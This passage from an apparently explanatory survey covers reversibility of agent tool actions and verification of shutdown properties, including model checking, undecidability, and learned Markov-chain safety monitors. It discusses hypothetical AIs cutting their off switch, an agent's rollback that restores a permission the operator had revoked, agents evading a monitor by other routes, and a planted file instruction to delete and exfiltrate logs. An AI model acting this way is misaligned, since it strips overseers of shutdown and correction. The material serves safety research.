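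Current systems are also worst at undoing their effects on the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it found, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments is even rarer. In most of these systems, an operator who finds a poisoned memory can't trace which actions it caused.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside software. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148.

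| Class | Meaning | Tools in the registry | Tools in the review | Reviewer's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | Can be compensated for at a known, limited cost | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because a person must help | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 65 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. These counts don't measure accuracy, because the registry is a draft and the reviewer, a co-author, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The reasons for the differences are more informative, and include different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could perform the recovery. The review included all 31 tools that the registry calls exactly restorable, but the reviewer put only two of all the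 tools reviewed in that class.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the actor must already be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

In tests of several undo procedures, some left residues. In Git, which tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit normally restored everything that was measured. But if a merge was in progress, it restored the files and lost the markers that recorded the merge. In the database SQLite, creating and then deleting a table that used automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table.

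Comparing states on everything measured still treats two states as equivalent if they differ only in what was not measured. For Git, the measurements left out timestamps, the log of past positions and orphaned objects. If the measurements had included these, even the ordinary undo would have failed. Nobody would object to leaving out the timestamps, but the merge markers matter to anyone in the middle of a merge.

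The right class can also depend on circumstances that the tool's name doesn't indicate. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

### Restoring the past and erasing later work

Restoring an old state can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a colleague edit it afterwards, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

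| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | erases the colleague's work | erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | removes only the agent's edit | leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database and in Git. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. In Git, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

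Restoring the saved copy fully satisfies the definition of reversibility, because it returns the file to its starting state. The successful merge instead produces the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing and the colleague had carried on. This state is the inaction baseline, and it seems a much better target when other people are also making changes.

The distinction matters for corrigibility because the later change may be a correction. Suppose an agent edits a settings file, and the operator then revokes one of the agent's permissions in the same file. If the agent undoes its edit by restoring the copy it saved beforehand, it also gives itself the permission back.

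### Why disclosure can't be undone

If a state includes only the sender's own systems, deleting a sent message restores the earlier state. But the reader still knows what the message said, and the agent cannot reliably remove that knowledge. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the tool can delete the message later. A backup cannot lower the class, because it restores only files.

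In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith call unintended changes to what others know or believe "epistemic side effects". Almost any action can have them. Their *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023) opens with the example of someone picking up their car keys, which reveals that they are going out. The researchers extended an existing method to avoid some of these effects in some cases, but they describe the general problem as open.

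If every change in anyone's knowledge counts as a difference between states, the graph is nearly a tree again. People remember what they have seen, so a state that includes their memories includes much of its own history, and no observed action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by ignoring incidental notifications, such as an automatic email about a changed file. They acknowledge the need for clearer guidance on distinguishing these notifications from intended disclosure.

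Zhai and colleagues instead class a sent email as an action the agent can compensate for, by sending a correction. Both classifications can be right, depending on what the email said. If it gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction fixes the problem. If it contained a password, a correction is useless, but changing the password works. The reader still remembers the old password but can't do anything with it, so the state after the change is equivalent to the state before the email in terms of what people can attain. If the email revealed a medical secret, neither remedy works.

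Reading may also need to count as an action with effects, because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that records only one fact about the history, whether the agent has read any data in the current session. Once it has, the guard requires approval for any call that could send data to a destination not on an approved list. They could identify 29 harmful actions in recorded attacks on agents. The guard would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval before every write would have stopped 18. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating a web request as possible disclosure. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

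### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score. Before a tool call that would change something, their program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it, using rules that a person has written for each tool. A step with an exact inverse scores $w$, the rule-writer's confidence in it. A step that can only be compensated for scores $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the share lost, for instance to a cancellation fee. Irreversible steps and outside effects score 0. The sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

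$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

The program refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, it allows a loss of 10%, which gives a score of 0.81, but not a loss of 15%, which gives 0.765. The choice of $\ell$ therefore determines how much the final state may differ from the original.

POLAR was tested with six language models on simulated customer service in three domains, where the agents were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they completed their tasks.

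| Domain | Models that improved | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.119 to +0.182 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.242 to +0.029 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.060 to +0.053 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 settings, mostly for weaker models. But task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. The program also never ran its undo sequences, so the experiment doesn't show whether they work.

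It also doesn't show that the scores helped. In a further test with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline domain has no such rules, so the program refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

The calls POLAR blocked most often included changes to flight bookings, returns and exchanges. It also blocked cancellations, which customers often use to stop something they no longer want. Similarly, a ban on irreversible actions forbids pressing the stop switch.

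## Whether such properties can be checked

An operator who wants to rely on AG EF off needs some way to find out whether it holds. With a complete list of states and edges, two searches are enough:

1. Start from the off states and follow edges backwards, marking every state from which the system can get to one of them. EF off holds in the marked states.
2. Start from the unmarked states and follow edges backwards again. AG EF off fails in every state this search finds, including those where it began.

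In the switch-and-record example, the first search marks 011 and 010, then marks 111 and 110 because "press" leads from them to the first two. It stops there because no other state has an edge to a marked one, which leaves 101 and 100 unmarked. The second search starts from these two and follows the "cut" edges backward to 111 and 110. AG EF off therefore fails in all four states where the AI is on, including the start state. If we delete the "cut" edges, the second search never reaches 111, so the property holds there.

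Neither search needs to follow an edge more than once, so the time grows in proportion to the number of edges, as it does for forced reachability. Lecture slides by Day and Atlee describe the general method, which labels each state with the formulas that are true in it. To check AG EF off, the program labels states with "off" first, then with EF off, then with the whole formula.

### Graphs too large to list

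Checking can be difficult because the number of states doubles with each yes/no fact used to describe a state, a problem known as state explosion. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and a hundred give more than $10^{30}$. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through the larger graph.

Symbolic model checking avoids listing the states by describing whole sets of them with formulas. The first search above found every state that fits the description "off, or switch intact". If the record consisted of 100 files instead of one, there would be $2^{102}$ states, but the same description would fit and the search would still stop after marking the states one press away. Programs often compress such formulas into binary decision diagrams, which they can combine without unpacking. The method helps only when the sets have short descriptions.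 For some relations, such as integer multiplication, the diagrams become enormous.

Bounded model checking searches only for violations within $k$ steps. It makes $k+1$ copies of the facts, one for each moment, adds the rules that connect each moment to the next, and uses a logic solver to find out whether any assignment of yes and no to these facts ends in a bad state. This often finds errors quickly. But if the solver finds nothing within 20 steps, there could still be a violation at step 21, unless we know that every reachable state is at most 20 steps from the start.

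Searching for one bad path works better for some properties than others. A path to a state with a cut switch is enough to disprove "the switch is always intact". Disproving AG EF off also requires proof that no continuation of the path leads to an off state, which the search doesn't provide. An operator may therefore do better to check the stricter property about the switch.

### Agents that nobody can predict

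If an agent can run arbitrary programs, there may be no finite graph to search. Nayebi considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten, and asks whether there is any chance that it will ever violate corrigibility. No program can answer this correctly for every agent and environment. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it the checker.
2. Take any computer program $P$ and build an agent that runs $P$ and otherwise does nothing. If $P$ finishes, the agent cuts the switch.
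3. This agent ever cuts the switch if and only if $P$ finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

If the agent is going to cut the switch, someone who simulates it for long enough will see it happen, but no general method can confirm that an agent will never cut it.

Simulation may not be able to confirm that AG EF off holds or that it fails. Suppose the AI can pick any whole number and run $P$ on it. The AI turns off when $P$ finishes, and nothing else can happen before then. AG EF off then holds exactly when $P$ finishes on every number. We would have to cover infinitely many numbers to confirm this, or show that $P$ runs forever on one of them to refute it.

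Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "There is a run in which the agent cuts the switch" is at the first level, written $\Sigma_1$. The formula AG EF off, which means "for every reachable state there is a path to an off state", is at the second level, written $\Pi_2$.

Nayebi uses the hierarchy to ask whether stronger oversight would help. Suppose the overseer can consult an oracle that correctly answers every question up to level $k$. Nayebi puts current proposals for oversight, such as having AIs debate each other, at level 1 or below. If agents can consult the oracle too, the proof still works, with $P$ replaced by a program that uses the oracle. The corollary places the question of whether such an agent ever misbehaves at $\Pi_{k+1}$, but the proof puts the opposite question there, so the original belongs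 at $\Sigma_{k+1}$. This slip doesn't affect the undecidability. More importantly, the argument doesn't cover an overseer whose oracle is stronger than anything the agents can consult.

### Checking the next few thousand steps

The question becomes decidable again if we ask only about the next $H$ steps. Nayebi assumes that a verifier can simulate the agent and its environment and recognise a violation, and that $H$ is at most a polynomial in the length of their description. The verifier runs the simulation many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and answers "safe" if the average is below 1/4. According to Nayebi, this procedure decides in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, whether the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is zero. $H$ could be thousands of tokens, as in current adversarial tests of language models.

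The test can only distinguish agents that never misbehave within the horizon from those that do so often. An agent that cuts the switch in one run out of ten will normally pass, because its average will be near 0.1. An exact test would be much harder. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a logic puzzle at random and cuts the switch only if the guess is right. The agent is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast exact test could quickly determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, which few complexity theorists think possible. Moldovan and Abbeel's hardness proof uses the same kind of puzzle.

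More runs let us put a lower limit on the probability of a violation in each run. After 3,000 independent runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident that this probability is below about 0.1%. But runs of $H$ steps can't detect an agent that waits until step $H+1$ to violate the property, however many we do.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still prove properties of particular programs and design programs to make such proofs easy. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, derive a similar impossibility result from Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary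 model, and that the architecture should guarantee that the system halts.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle we could search all their states. However, a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses "unverifiability" to cover both undecidability and intractability, since a decidable but intractable question may be no easier to answer in practice than an undecidable one.

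A graph property can sometimes avoid this problem because it concerns what the agent can do rather than what it will do. We can't predict whether the agent in Nayebi's proof will try to disable the off switch. But if the agent acts only through tool calls, and a filter blocks any call that would disable the switch, AG EF off can hold whatever $P$ does. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents that are easy to verify, but a filter restricts only the agent's actions. The filter works as long as the environment stays simple. If the agent can start programs that act outside the filter, the environment also contains arbitrary programs, and we face the same problem again.

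### Missing and invented edges

For most real agents, nobody has the true graph. Instead, someone writes a graph from memory, or a program estimates one from records. A missing or extra transition can change whether AG EF off holds.

| Real system | Error in the graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can cut the switch | "cut" is missing | wrongly passes |
| The AI can cut the switch, and nobody can repair it | includes a repair that always works | wrongly passes |
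| The AI can't cut the switch | includes "cut" | wrongly fails |
| The AI can't cut the switch | "press" is missing from 110 | wrongly fails |

Adding edges as a precaution therefore works for the simpler property that the system never reaches an unsafe state, but not for AG EF off. Baheri and Wei note that their certificate stays valid if the engineer lists too many possible results of an action, but not if one is missing. The may edges in a merged graph have the same limits.

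Language models aren't yet a reliable source of such graphs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a standard planning language had the right meaning. The review also describes a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other ways to break the rules. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without an error or a violation.

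Leaving a rare irreversible edge out of the graph can change the verdict on AG EF off, even if the edge's probability is tiny. Suppose the AI cuts the switch with probability 0.001 at each step, and we have records of 500 steps. There is a 61% chance that the records contain no cut, in which case a graph based on them omits the edge. That is an error of only 0.001 in one probability, but over 1,000 steps the real AI has a 63% chance of cutting the switch, while the graph gives 0%. An error of 0.3 in the probability of erasing the record would be much larger, yet it wouldn't change the verdict as long as the edges were right.

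Knowing which edges exist isn't enough to compute probabilities either. Suppose that at each step the human presses with probability $p$, the AI cuts with probability $c$, and otherwise nothing happens. The probability $x$ that the cut comes first satisfies

$$x=c+(1-p-c)\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{c}{p+c}.$$

If $p$ and $c$ are both 0.0001, then $x$ is 1/2. If we overestimate $c$ as 0.0003, we get 3/4, so an error of 0.0002 in one edge changes the answer by 0.25.

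Samples alone can't verify properties without a time limit, because an edge could always be too rare to have appeared. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) describes knowing a minimum transition probability as a fairly light assumption in many settings, such as chemical reactions. If every edge has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 observations of a state give a 95% chance of seeing any particular edge from it. Nobody knows such a minimum for an AI that might disable its off switch only in unusual circumstances.

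### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour

Several recent projects nevertheless learn probabilities from records of language-model agents. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state without separating the agent's choices from their results. An expert picks the yes/no facts that describe each state and labels some states unsafe. In the main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up.

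For each task, they recorded 30 runs and counted the transitions. They added one to the count of every transition that the expert considered possible. For example, if a state came up 30 times and one of its three possible successors never followed it, that successor gets a probability of 1/33 instead of 0. During a new run, the program looks up the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this probability is below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

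They tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings seem the better compromise, since they prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. False alarms are harder to judge because Wang and colleagues measured them only in a driving simulator, whose software isn't a language model. In safe simulator runs, the false alarm rate was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

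Thirty runs are also far too few for a guarantee. Under the stricter of the two methods, 95% confidence that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. A margin of 0.1 is still too wide for a rare disaster, since an agent that disables its off switch in 8% of runs could appear almost perfectly safe. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. The chain describes only one agent's behaviour, so it has to be rebuilt for each new model.

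*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a Markov chain fits the recorded runs before using it. Its program groups similar steps into states automatically, fits the chain to half of the runs and compares its predictions with the other half. It also checks whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state is known, which it shouldn't in a Markov chain. On seven controlled test systems, the predicted and observed chances of success within a given number of steps differed by at most 0.053. The paper leaves raw records from standard agent benchmarks to future work. A good fit is also weak evidence about an edge that appears in one run out of 10,000.

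### Allowing for what the records leave out

Baheri and Wei take more account of missing edges. For each probability, they consider every value that the records can't rule out and assume the worst, instead of using a single estimate. If there are too few records of an action in some state, they assume it could have any of the results the engineer listed. Their filter then forbids actions until the risk is low enough, whichever agent is choosing the actions.

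The researchers tested this in a simulated file system with 16 states, defined by four yes/no facts. The records came from 4,000 runs of a careful agent that never took a harmful route. A model built directly from the observed frequencies gave a certified risk of zero, yet an agent that tried to do harm succeeded every time. The researchers' filter stopped that agent completely while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action. Forbidding every combination with fewer than ten observations also stopped it, but ruled out 80.2%.

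They then put seven agents behind the filter, six of them based on small language models. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of each agent's runs were unsafe. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe, so the average unsafe rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

This guarantee still depends on the engineer's choice of facts. When Baheri and Wei left out whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in four of the seven state–action pairs that had enough data to test. The test can show that a fact is missing, but it can't show that the engineer has included every fact needed.

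The guarantee also assumes that a "halt" action hands control to a human from every state not labelled unsafe. If the engineer doesn't label states where the switch has been cut as unsafe, the calculation assumes that shutdown still works in them. If the engineer does label them unsafe, the guarantee limits the probability that any agent behind the filter will cut the switch within a fixed number of steps.
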